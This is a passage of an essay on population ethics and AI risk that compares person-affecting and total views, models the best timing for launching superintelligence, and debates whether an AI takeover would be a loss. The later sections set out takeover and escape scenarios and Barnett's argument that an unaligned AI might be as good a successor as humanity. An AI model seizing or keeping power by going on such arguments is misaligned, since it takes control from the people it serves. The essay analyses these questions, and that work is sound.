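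Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, illustrates it with a present person, Adam, and three future people whose lives will be only slightly good. If Adam were made slightly worse off, three different people with much better lives could exist instead. On a narrow view, we should not make Adam worse off, because only he would have a complaint. This holds however many future people there are and however much better off the replacements would be.

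Other narrow views treat any two outcomes in which different people exist as incomparable. On these views, no figure exists for either programme. None exists for malaria nets either, because saving children also changes who is born later.

Neutrality of this kind may not protect the present generation from large demands. Steele (2022) accepts in *Neutrality about creating good lives* that this view rules out the claim that enough future lives can outweigh harm to people today. But enough of them may still offset the harm, so that the harmful option is no longer worse, a problem Broome calls "greedy neutrality". Suppose the billion dollars cut extinction risk by 1 in a million. In expectation, it would save 8,000 present lives, compared with 200,000 if spent on nets, and add 100 million future lives. If those extra lives make the two options incomparable, as Steele argues they can, someone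 who is neutral about creating people cannot conclude that nets are better.

A wide view keeps the neutrality about numbers but still cares how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Thomas gives a precise version for choosing between options A and B, where A contains at least as many people. It adds three amounts:

1. the gain or loss to people who exist either way;
2. the difference in average welfare between the other people in A and the other people in B, multiplied by the number of them in B;
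3. the welfare of A's surplus people, but only if it is negative.

When outcomes are uncertain, the same sum uses expected numbers and expected welfare. The extinction programme adds 10 billion surplus people with good lives, who count for nothing, so it still costs $1,250 per life. The steering programme changes the second amount, so its full benefit counts and it still costs 20 cents per life's worth of welfare. The loss in a bad future is therefore smaller when fewer people live in it. If a takeover left only 10^11 people with half-good lives, steering away from it would cost about $200 per life's worth of welfare. If it left nobody, future people would again count for nothing.

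Meacham's wide view, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, works differently. It pairs people in one outcome with counterparts in another, and it belongs to a family of theories on which we should minimize harm, where a person's harm is the gap between their actual welfare and the best they could have had. An empty future contains nobody who is harmed in this sense, so on this view painless extinction is as good as the best available future and better than a mediocre one. Greaves counts a version of this result as a difficulty, since it gives us a reason not to create someone with an excellent life merely because that life could have been better.

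*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) also argues against both narrow and wide views. Suppose we can create Amy at welfare 1, Bobby at welfare 100, or both at welfare 10. A narrow view permits creating Amy at 1 when the only alternative is creating Bobby at 100. But when we can also create both, creating Amy alone seems wrong because she could have had 10, and creating both seems wrong because Bobby could have had 100. Adding an option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone. A narrow view can avoid this result only by permitting one of the two options that seemed wrong. Wide views have a different problem when the decisions about Amy and Bobby are made one after the other.

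### Miserable lives and the asymmetry

Complete neutrality about creating new people implies that creating someone who will live in agony is not bad, which almost nobody accepts. The asymmetry is the claim that we ought not to create people with bad lives but have no duty to create people with good ones. Thomas explains its appeal by arguing that a miserable person has a complaint against whoever created them, while someone who would have been happy but was never created does not exist to complain.

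Taken strictly, the asymmetry implies that happy future people cannot make up for miserable ones. Any long future will contain some miserable people, so survival looks bad on this view. The extinction programme saves 800,000 present lives and adds 10 billion future ones in expectation. If more than 1 in 12,500 of those future lives were as bad as a saved life is good, the programme would do more harm than good.

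Thomas rejects the strict reading, borrowing a distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. On his view, the happiness of most future people cannot oblige us to create them, but it can make creating them permissible even though a few others will suffer. This seems the better version because it fits how most people think about having children, any of whom might have a terrible life.

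Both versions leave a strong reason to prevent future misery, even when combined with a narrow view. If 1% of the people in the worse future have miserable lives and nobody in the better one does, the steering programme prevents 100 million miserable lives in expectation, at $10 each. It doesn't matter that different people would exist in the better future, because someone in agony has a complaint about their own life, however anyone else's would have gone. Thomas concludes that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. How much suffering the future is likely to hold is a separate question.

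### Whether steering rescues longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction depends on controversial population ethics, but they argue that the case for strong longtermism does not, because AI also gives us a way to influence futures in which many people exist. One of their examples is an AI takeover. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses a superintelligence to entrench an ideology and later hands control to the superintelligence. They expect a large population in both cases for as long as civilization lasts, so safety and policy work would change how well those lives go.

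The argument needs the moral premise that if roughly the same number of people will exist either way, it is better that they have better lives, even if they are different people. Total, average, critical-level and wide views all accept this premise. So do critical-range views, since any level within the range cancels out when populations are equal in size.

Only narrow views imply otherwise, and Greaves and MacAskill dismiss them as implausible for this reason. The dismissal is fair if a view cannot rank bliss above hell when the two futures contain different people. It is less convincing against a narrow view that includes the asymmetry, which counts hell as worse and is indifferent only between bliss and mediocrity. That indifference is still hard to accept when trillions of lives are at stake, but someone who thinks morality is about complaints may accept it.

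The assumption that the population will be "roughly fixed" is weaker. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for an Earth-bound civilization range from 10^14 future lives without digital minds to 10^18 with them. Suppose a takeover produced ten times as many people as a human-led future, with lives half as good. On the total view this would be an improvement, because there would be five times as much welfare, but on the average and wide views it would be a loss. The theories agree about steering only if the two futures are similar in size, or if lives after a takeover would be bad enough to outweigh the larger population. The comparison also assumes that AI minds count morally. If AI killed everyone and left behind machines that felt nothing, there would be no future population to benefit, and the case would again be one of extinction.

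The remaining premise is that money can improve the odds. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 1 in 100,000 per billion dollars covers extinction and every other catastrophe at least as bad. On a wide view, a catastrophe matters beyond its effect on people alive today only if it leaves a large population. If such catastrophes make up a tenth of the total, $1 billion lowers their chance by 1 in a million. With 10^14 lives at half their possible quality, this costs $20 per life's worth of welfare, still 250 times better than nets. Spending $1 billion would match nets if it lowered the chance by about 1 in 250 million.

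The argument therefore works under average, critical-level and wide views, provided that the populations are comparable in size and the effects last. It fails under narrow views without the asymmetry, and works under narrow views with it only to the extent that the future might contain misery. Where it works, it supports improving the future rather than ensuring that future people exist.

*My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024) says that if such views are true, effective altruists probably spend far too much on existential risk. That conclusion is reasonable for asteroid defence, but it does not follow for AI work that protects people now alive or improves a future in which people exist.

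### Effects on the five claims

The table gives the results for each theory, assuming that future lives are as good as present ones unless noted otherwise. The steering column gives the cost per life's worth of welfare.

| Theory | Extinction programme | Steering programme | Main change to the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $0.10 | $0.20 | None |
| Critical-level, c at half of typical welfare | $0.20 | $0.20 | None |
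| Critical-level, c above typical welfare | Harmful | $0.20 | Agenda: improve the future, do not prolong it |
| Average | $0.10 to $1,250, depending on the background | $0.20 | Overriding priority of preventing extinction depends on past animals and aliens |
| Wide (Thomas's version) | $1,250 | $0.20 | Overriding priority moves from extinction to steering |
| Narrow, counting only people who exist either way | $1,250 | No value | Overriding priority fails |
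| Narrow with the asymmetry | $1,250, or harmful on the strict reading | $10 per miserable life prevented, if 1% are miserable | Agenda: prevent extreme suffering |

The public-spending claim holds under nearly every theory, because it depends only on the present lives that the programme to prevent extinction saves. It fails only under theories that count human survival as bad enough to cancel that benefit, and even those can support public spending on steering.

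The claim that AI safety work is the best donation depends more on which view is right. If steering brings no benefit, a donor who holds a narrow view is back to the 1-in-40,000 break-even test against malaria nets. On Thomas's wide view, work that prevents extinction faces the same test, but work that improves a populated future can easily pass it. Thomas also describes "soft" views, which permit creating happy people at some cost to the present generation. On these views, a donor could choose the programme to prevent extinction even if nets would save more people now alive, but would not have to.

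Most AI safety work does not fit under just one programme. Research that keeps AI systems under human control might prevent extinction in some scenarios and a bad but populated future in others. A total utilitarian can fund it without knowing which outcome it would prevent. A donor with a wide view needs to know how much of the benefit comes from preventing a bad but populated future, and the expert surveys that combine extinction with permanent disempowerment do not provide that figure. For donors unsure which theory is right, Greaves and Ord show that weighting the theories by their probability favours the total and critical-level views as the number of lives grows.

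The delay claim depends on population ethics in a different way, because a narrow view gives sick people waiting for new medicines far more relative weight than the total view does.

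## Whether to slow AI down

People who agree on funding AI safety can still disagree about slowing AI down, because a slowdown would also delay cures. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and advanced AI might find ways to prevent most of those deaths.

If the billion-dollar programme achieved its 1-in-10,000 cut in extinction risk by delaying AI, it would save an expected 800,000 people now alive. But if AI would have ended ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, slightly more people than that would die during a five-day delay. Someone who counts only present people should then reject a longer delay. On the total view, the same cut in risk also adds 10 billion future lives in expectation, which can justify a much longer delay.

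### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be best for people now alive. Bostrom is a philosopher best known for arguing that extinction matters because it would destroy a vast future, but here he leaves future generations out. He compares AI development to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette.

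His simplest model offers only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

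(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom has since said that the model does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it leaves out much that matters besides life expectancy.

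It also leaves out the option of launching later, when AI may be safer.

### When to stop waiting

A simple rule lies behind most models of timing. Let h be the yearly hazard of waiting, which is the chance that whoever stands to benefit is lost during the year. Let p be the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe, and V the value of a success. If we ignore life before the launch and count a catastrophe as worth nothing (which Matthew Barnett disputes, since AI successors might have valuable lives), then

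value of launching after t years = V × e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

The middle term is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the final one is the chance that the launch succeeds. Another year of waiting shrinks the middle term by a fraction h and increases the final one as safety work lowers p. Waiting pays as long as the proportional gain in the chance of success is larger than h, and the time to launch is when the two are equal. If p falls at a steady rate r, the yearly gain is r × p ÷ (1 − p). Setting this equal to h gives the risk at which to launch:

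p = h ÷ (h + r)

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about two percentage points. The chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. Whether this is worth a year's wait depends on the hazard.

| Yearly hazard | What it measures | Risk at which to launch | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
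| 2.5% | A constant death rate that leaves people 40 years on average | 20% | None | None |
| 0.76% | The world's present death rate | 7.1% | 10 years | None |
| 0.1% | A high estimate of background extinction risk | 1.0% | 30 years | 16 years |
| 0.01% | A lower estimate of background extinction risk | 0.1% | 53 years | 39 years |

Person-affecting and impersonal views can therefore use the same rule and disagree only about what the hazard is. For someone who cares about people now alive, it is that they die before the launch. Those deaths matter much less to someone who cares about all future generations, because other people will be there to benefit, so the relevant hazard is that something else destroys humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) applies the rule to this second hazard, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

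On the total view, longer lives for present people still count, but they make little difference. If eight billion people each lived 1,400 years, they would have as much life as about 160 billion people living 70 years each. The cautious estimate of future lives is a hundred trillion.

Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is too high for short delays. A child would be as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old, and about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, when the actual number is about 62 million. With actual death rates, the best delay is nearly ten years even on the person-affecting view, if the risk from AI starts at 20%. It is slightly less than ten years because people now alive become more likely to die as they age.

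The rule also explains why Bostrom reached a nearly opposite conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued there that delaying technology wastes enormous numbers of possible lives, but even a very long delay can be worth it if it lowers existential risk. If humanity's future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses at most a billionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, which is as much as ten million years of delay would lose.

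Such enormous delays make sense only if nothing else is likely to destroy humanity in the meantime. If the background risk is 0.01% a year, each year of waiting adds about as much risk as the billion-dollar programme removes. On the total view, achieving the programme's reduction in risk would then justify a delay of about a year, compared with five days if only present people count.

In Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs, and a planner who wants to maximize total welfare decides when to switch it off. The best stopping time depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If it falls quickly, further growth soon stops being worth the yearly risk. The value of longer life does not fall in the same way, so the planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers mortality.

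### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom's fuller models count life before the launch as well as after it. They also add further considerations one at a time, so each column of the table includes all the assumptions of the column to its left.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Length of life only | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Diminishing value of extra years |
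|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling 10% a year | None | None | None | None |
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20%, falling 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

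Delays are short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. They can also be short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but useful.

The discount rate here is a pure time preference, which counts a year of life for less because it comes later. It has two opposite effects. It shrinks the reward for a successful launch, since most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, those 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now, while the 40 years that people already expect are worth 18. A catastrophe would then take from people more than half as much as success could give them, which is a reason to be careful. But if life would be much better after the launch than before it, every year of waiting postpones the improvement, and discounting makes the delay a greater loss.

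Which effect is larger depends on how much better life would become. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch is longer but no better. If life is also twice as good, the same change shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

Diminishing value means a tenth extra century is worth less to a person than the first. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although the expected number of years is the same as if they refused. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would turn down the flip. Using this curve lengthens most delays, but the risk at launch is still high. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in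 the model is when it reaches 20.6%. The curve comes from studies of ordinary lifespans and may not hold for lives of many centuries.

Giving priority to the worse off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failure, and many of them would not live to see a later launch. The view that a life is complete at about 70, so that further years add little, would reverse this. Success would then be worth less, and the young would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom rejects this view because the drawbacks of old age come mostly from poor health, which he assumes AI would cure.

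### What people want besides a longer life

The most serious objection is that people now alive care about more than their own lifespans. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström writes that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis does not account for this. Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said that ordinary people want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. The objection does not depend on the total view, because the people with these wishes already exist. A person-affecting theory that counts what people want, and not only how their lives go, has to include these wishes.

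Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he suggests in the paper that the two roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which he has put off and may never write. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

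Habryka is right about this, and even moderate concern for later generations changes the result a great deal. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Few people who care at all whether humanity continues would refuse that trade, so Bostrom's short delays are poor guidance for most people, although they may be right for someone purely self-interested.

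Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the world's population, and he thinks building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority. Bostrom holds that one can compare the consequences of different launch dates without settling who should choose between them. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it weakens the comparison with surgery. A heart patient accepts a risk to their own life, whereas a few companies would be accepting the risk of superintelligence for everybody. A majority could also vote to wait, and so impose an earlier death on people who would have taken the risk. Consent is therefore a reason to let the public decide, but it does not favour either launching or waiting.

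The models also assume that everyone would get the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under an AI or the people who control it. If a failed launch could lead to such an outcome, it has negative value, and the best delay is longer.

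One LessWrong critic pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying, but it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are reasons to reject the second option, but they don't justify accepting a 97% chance of killing everyone.

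Häggström accuses Bostrom of presenting a case for speed while leaving himself the excuse that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom says that he would not endorse that view all things considered, and that the paper supports no particular policy on its own. Yet he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying that this holds only if future generations do not count. The criticism of his presentation is fair, but it does not show an error in the models.

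### Pausing early or late

The benefit of a pause may depend on its timing. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system with human-level abilities instead of guessing what it will be like, so he advises reaching that point quickly and then slowing down ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one of his scenarios, such a system arrives in five years, and safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year until then. The rate of improvement jumps to 70% a year for the next three and a half months, drops to 25% for a year after that, and then returns to 10%. The best plan in this scenario is to pause once the system exists, for about three and a half months if the risk today is 20% and about 16 months if it is 50%.

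Both pauses end when one of the assumed periods of fast progress ends. Their length therefore depends on how long Bostrom assumes researchers will keep learning quickly, and he has no measurements of this. His general point is more plausible, since tests on the actual system should be more informative than tests on its predecessors. But waiting for that system before pausing works only if developers can still stop at that stage. Competition may make stopping impossible, and a dangerous system may already have escaped their control.

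Medical progress could also change the best date to launch superintelligence. If ordinary medicine greatly slowed ageing first, people could wait longer for a safe launch. Bostrom models this scenario and finds that the best delay grows, in some cases from about one year to more than six. A LessWrong commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is. Bostrom agreed that longevity research would be a good way to make waiting less harmful, but noted that progress has been slow.

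He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ends. Governments might create oppressive powers to enforce it, or a temporary ban might become permanent. On the total view, the risk of a permanent ban matters most. If each year of a pause carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban, and such a ban would be as bad as extinction, the hazard rises from 0.01% to 1.01% a year. The best delay, starting from a 20% risk, then falls from 53 years to about 8. A permanent ban would probably be much less bad than extinction, because people could still live good lives without superintelligence, but longtermists who favour a long pause still need to know how it would end.

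In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects.

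Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The pause probably has a much smaller effect on the world than on Anthropic, since Anthropic's competitors did not have to wait.

Suppose the delay postpones both dangerous capabilities and the medical benefits of AI by only two to three days. Between 340,000 and 510,000 people who might have been saved will die before the benefits arrive. For someone who counts only present people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 20,000. On the total view, with a background risk of 0.01% a year, a reduction of about 1 in 1.5 million is enough. Meeting even the stricter threshold takes only about two days' worth of extra safety progress at the ordinary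 rate, if the risk is 10% and normally falls by a tenth each year. Six weeks of extra work by a large group of researchers could plausibly achieve that, so if the wider delay is this short, what Anthropic did can be justified on both views.

They would be more likely to disagree if every leading company had stopped and AI's benefits had arrived a full six weeks later. About seven million people would die in that time. The pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1,100 to be worthwhile for present people, but by only 1 in 87,000 on the total view.

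## Whether a future controlled by AI would be a loss

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization, but an AI that killed everyone, or that took control and let people live, might go on to build a civilization far larger than ours. That matters to anyone who gives equal weight to the welfare of every being that can feel, because the machines might have good lives too.

Longtermist arguments usually leave out the possibility that a future controlled by AI could be good. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes the prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value, and he lists human extinction and misaligned AI takeover among them. If a takeover led to a good future of a different kind, preventing it would gain much less than the hundred trillion lives that make the longtermist case so strong.

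### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI share human preferences, but he opposes pausing AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of welfare, have no clear reason to prevent an AI takeover.

One argument starts from the premise that total utilitarianism does not favor humans as such. A being counts if it is conscious or, on some versions, if it has preferences. An AI that wants paperclips might get as much satisfaction from a paperclip as a person gets from a luxury watch, and the theory would count the satisfaction of both.

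Barnett then argues that unaligned AIs may well be conscious. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information that way too. Even unaligned AIs will probably also share many human ideas about what is valuable, because developers train them largely on human writing.

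Barnett's remaining premise is that humans may not fill the future with welfare either. Few people are total utilitarians. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, prefer small families with high incomes to large ones with low incomes, and would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with computers full of happy minds. He concludes that an AI-run future is not clearly worse in expectation, so alignment work may have roughly zero value for a total utilitarian. He still thinks alignment work is valuable for people now alive, whom a hostile AI might kill.

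In a later essay, Barnett applies this to Bostrom's argument that a small cut in existential risk can justify a long delay. He says the argument works for asteroids, but works for AI only if one adds that the lives of AIs would be worth less than ours. Without that addition, he thinks, the argument rests on a wish to preserve the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason. Concern for living people does not clearly support delay either. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk from AI from 2% to 1%, but 680 million people, about 8% of humanity, die during the pause of causes that AI might have prevented.

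Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by claiming that AIs would feel nothing or would suffer, but he says advocates of delay rarely make that case. He has found a gap in the standard argument, though the gap is not evidence that an AI-run future would be about as good as a human one.

### What share of the value survives a takeover

Let s be the expected welfare of an AI-run future divided by that of a human-run one, and assume for now that the human-run future would be good. Then

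long-term value of preventing a takeover = value of a human-run future × (1 − s)

Suppose the billion-dollar programme lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 1 in 10,000. With 10^14 future lives at stake, its long-term benefit is equal to the welfare of 10 billion × (1 − s) lives.

| s | The AI-run future | Long-term effect of the programme | Cost per life's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | As bad as the human one would be good | Gains 20 billion | $0.05 |
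| 0 | Machines that feel nothing | Gains 10 billion | $0.10 |
| 0.5 | Half as good | Gains 5 billion | $0.20 |
| 0.9 | Nearly as good | Gains 1 billion | $1 |
| 1 | Equally good | None | No long-term benefit |
| 1.1 | Slightly better | Loses 1 billion | Harmful |

At s = 0.9, a tenth of the original benefit remains, and the programme is still 5,000 times better than malaria nets. Its long-term benefit falls to the level of nets only when s reaches about 0.99998. A total utilitarian who is unsure whether s is slightly below or above 1 therefore should not treat the programme as neutral, because it is one of the best things money can buy if s is below 1 and extremely harmful if s is above 1.

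If a takeover would kill everyone, the programme saves 800,000 present people in expectation, however happy the machines would be. On the total view, though, the machines' welfare outweighs the deaths of all present people if s exceeds 1.00008.

Barnett himself once guessed that unaligned AI built tomorrow would produce about 15% of the value of aligned AI. A critic in the same exchange put an AI takeover at 10–30% of the value of human control. Under either guess, the programme costs between 11 and 14 cents. But Barnett's figure partly reflects his attachment to people alive today, so it is not an estimate of s for a total utilitarian.

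### Consciousness, values and keeping options open

If AIs are not conscious, s is zero for anyone who thinks only conscious beings have welfare. Barnett replies that aligned and unaligned AIs will be trained similarly, so probably either both will be conscious or neither will. He expects economic efficiency to determine which kind of AI does most of the work in a human-run future too.

This answer only partly succeeds. If no machine can feel, an AI-run future without humans would contain nobody who can feel, whereas a human-run future would at least contain humans. Humans who discovered that machines cannot feel could also decide not to fill the universe with them, while an unfeeling AI might have no reason to care. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah adds that pain and pleasure may exist because animals learn and think with the same brain. Today's AI models do most of their learning in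 a separate training process, so they may not need feelings. Shah gave this idea roughly a 20% chance but said the number was made up.

The disagreement about values is harder to settle. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks almost all the welfare in a vast future will come from people or AIs who deliberately create good lives, and very little from ordinary economic activity. If a tenth of the people in power want to do this and the rest compete for status by buying land on Earth, the tenth could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. On this view, the value of a future controlled by AI depends on whether the AIs in charge would include any such group, and whether their idea of a good life would be close to ours. Greenblatt thinks even two agents who both try to create good experiences could differ a hundredfold in how much good they get from the same computer.

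Barnett replies that pleasure counts equally whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons, so an AI that made itself blissful would add as much welfare as one that made another AI blissful. Greenblatt answers that selfish agents have little reason to create many others, so they would produce little pleasure compared with what the same resources could support.

In a simple model from Shah, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives your values a weight of one in a thousand, while an AI whose values are drawn at random gives them an average weight of one in a million. If the good done were proportional to these weights, s would be 0.001.

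Barnett objects that real AIs will not have random values, and that caring about good experiences may be a simple idea that many kinds of mind would reach. He also compares a takeover to the way each human generation normally replaces the last. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it may not last among humans either. Shah accepts that human values drift, but expects to have more in common with future humans than with AIs, because future humans will share his biology and much of his culture.

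Shah has the stronger argument in this exchange, though his model exaggerates the gap. The relevant AIs are also atypical, because they are the ones that would seize power. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, describes today's AIs as nicer than people. Yet he regards a takeover as evidence that training failed to instil the values the AI's designers wanted, and he sees some chance that the AI would do nothing of value. He adds that the humans most willing to seize power are probably unusually callous. An AI-run future might therefore be better than one run by a human dictator but worse than one in which power remains widely shared.

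One argument for alignment work does not require knowing how good a future controlled by AI would be. Paul Christiano, who thinks some unaligned AIs might be good successors, would still prefer to build aligned ones, because humans could hand over control later if that turned out to be right. An AI that had seized power would be unlikely to give it back.

Suppose an AI-run future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human-run one, so its relative value, s, averages 1. Suppose also that humans who stay in charge never hand over control when the AI-run future would be worthless, and have a 10% chance of handing it over when that future would be better. Keeping humans in charge then adds, on average, 5% of the value of a human-run future (½ × 10% × 1). The programme therefore adds welfare equivalent to 500 million lives, at $2 per life, whereas a calculation that simply sets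 s to 1 gives it no long-term value.

Barnett answers that this favours human values arbitrarily, and that waiting is not neutral because people alive today will die in the meantime. His point about deaths is a good argument against long delays, but it does not help a total utilitarian choose between humans and AIs. The argument is weaker where it assumes that humans would use their freedom well. They might never look into the question, or might permanently forbid any transfer of power.

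Some people already argue for deliberately transferring control to AI. A newsletter article from Forethought proposes giving a large role to AIs that reflect on philosophy, on the grounds that they would pursue objective values if those exist and an improved version of human values if they do not. Even if that is right, it is a reason to choose the AIs carefully, which people could not do in a hostile takeover.

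### Delay and the choice of work

The value of s also changes how long a total utilitarian should delay AI. The rule of launching once the risk falls to h ÷ (h + r) assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If it leaves a share s, and h is still the yearly hazard of waiting and r the yearly fall in risk, the threshold rises to

p = h ÷ [(1 − s) × (h + r)]

Suppose s is the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a human-run one. If the risk of AI takeover starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background extinction risk is 0.01% a year, the best delay is 53 years when s = 0, 30 years when s = 0.9 and 7 years when s = 0.99. Above 0.995, there is no reason to wait. Barnett is right that the utilitarian case for delay needs a premise about the worth of AI lives, but it is enough to assume that an AI-run future would be a few percent worse.

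For the agenda claim, s is something research might raise. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, raising s by 0.001 adds as much expected welfare as the billion-dollar programme does when s = 0. Christiano wrote in 2018 that his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy was which AIs would be good successors. Besides work on keeping AIs under control, a total utilitarian could reasonably fund research on AI consciousness and on the values of AIs that might escape control. Someone who cares only about present people would have much less reason to fund that research.

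### Objections that hold however good the successors are

Many people would object to a takeover even if the machines were happier than we are. Some care about humanity the way people care about their families. Barnett calls this speciesist, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary it sounds. He also imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys a century of utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, which would show that they care more about actual people than about the species.

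The choice shows only that the survival of the species is not all that matters, since everyone alive also loses a hundred years of happiness in the second future. The charge of inconsistency applies only to people who claim to be impartial. But attachment to humanity supports the overriding-priority claim less than it may seem to. Someone who counts every future human life and no AI life can set s at zero and keep the whole hundred trillion, but there is no such number to multiply by if humanity's survival is valued as a single good, like the survival of a language.

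A different objection appeals to rights. A farmer may not seize a neighbour's land merely because he would grow more on it, and an AI that took the world from its inhabitants would wrong them in the same way. One of Barnett's critics extends this to later generations, arguing that we inherited our institutions partly in trust for them and may not give away the influence they would have had. Because rights of this kind restrict how power may change hands, they count strongly against a violent takeover but much less against a gradual transfer that people had freely chosen.

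The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views about extinction by superintelligence into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, it is also bad because something valuable would be missing afterwards, such as future happiness, art or the completion of science. On pro-extinctionist views, the world would be better without us, although most defenders of these views reject violent means.

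The groups disagree most clearly about a painless extinction, such as one in which a superintelligence persuades everyone, with sound arguments, to stop having children. This outcome is not bad on an equivalence view, may be a tragedy on a further-loss view, and would be welcome to a pro-extinctionist. If the AI kills everyone instead, nearly all the groups agree that the killing is terrible. Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, also expects an approaching extinction to cause special despair, because nobody could take comfort in the thought that life would go on.

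Torres mostly sets aside successors whose lives would matter morally, but the classification of views on extinction can include them. For an equivalence theorist, whether we have such successors makes no difference to how bad our extinction would be. Further-loss theorists would disagree about whether successors make it less bad, depending on which losses they count. Happy machines could replace lost welfare and perhaps finish our science, but they could not replace a specifically human way of life.

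People who agree that we should prevent human extinction may disagree about whether being replaced by AI would count. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Greaves and MacAskill count as human any descendants with comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. On either definition, conscious machines could replace every member of our species without humanity going extinct.

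### The charge of suicidal compassion

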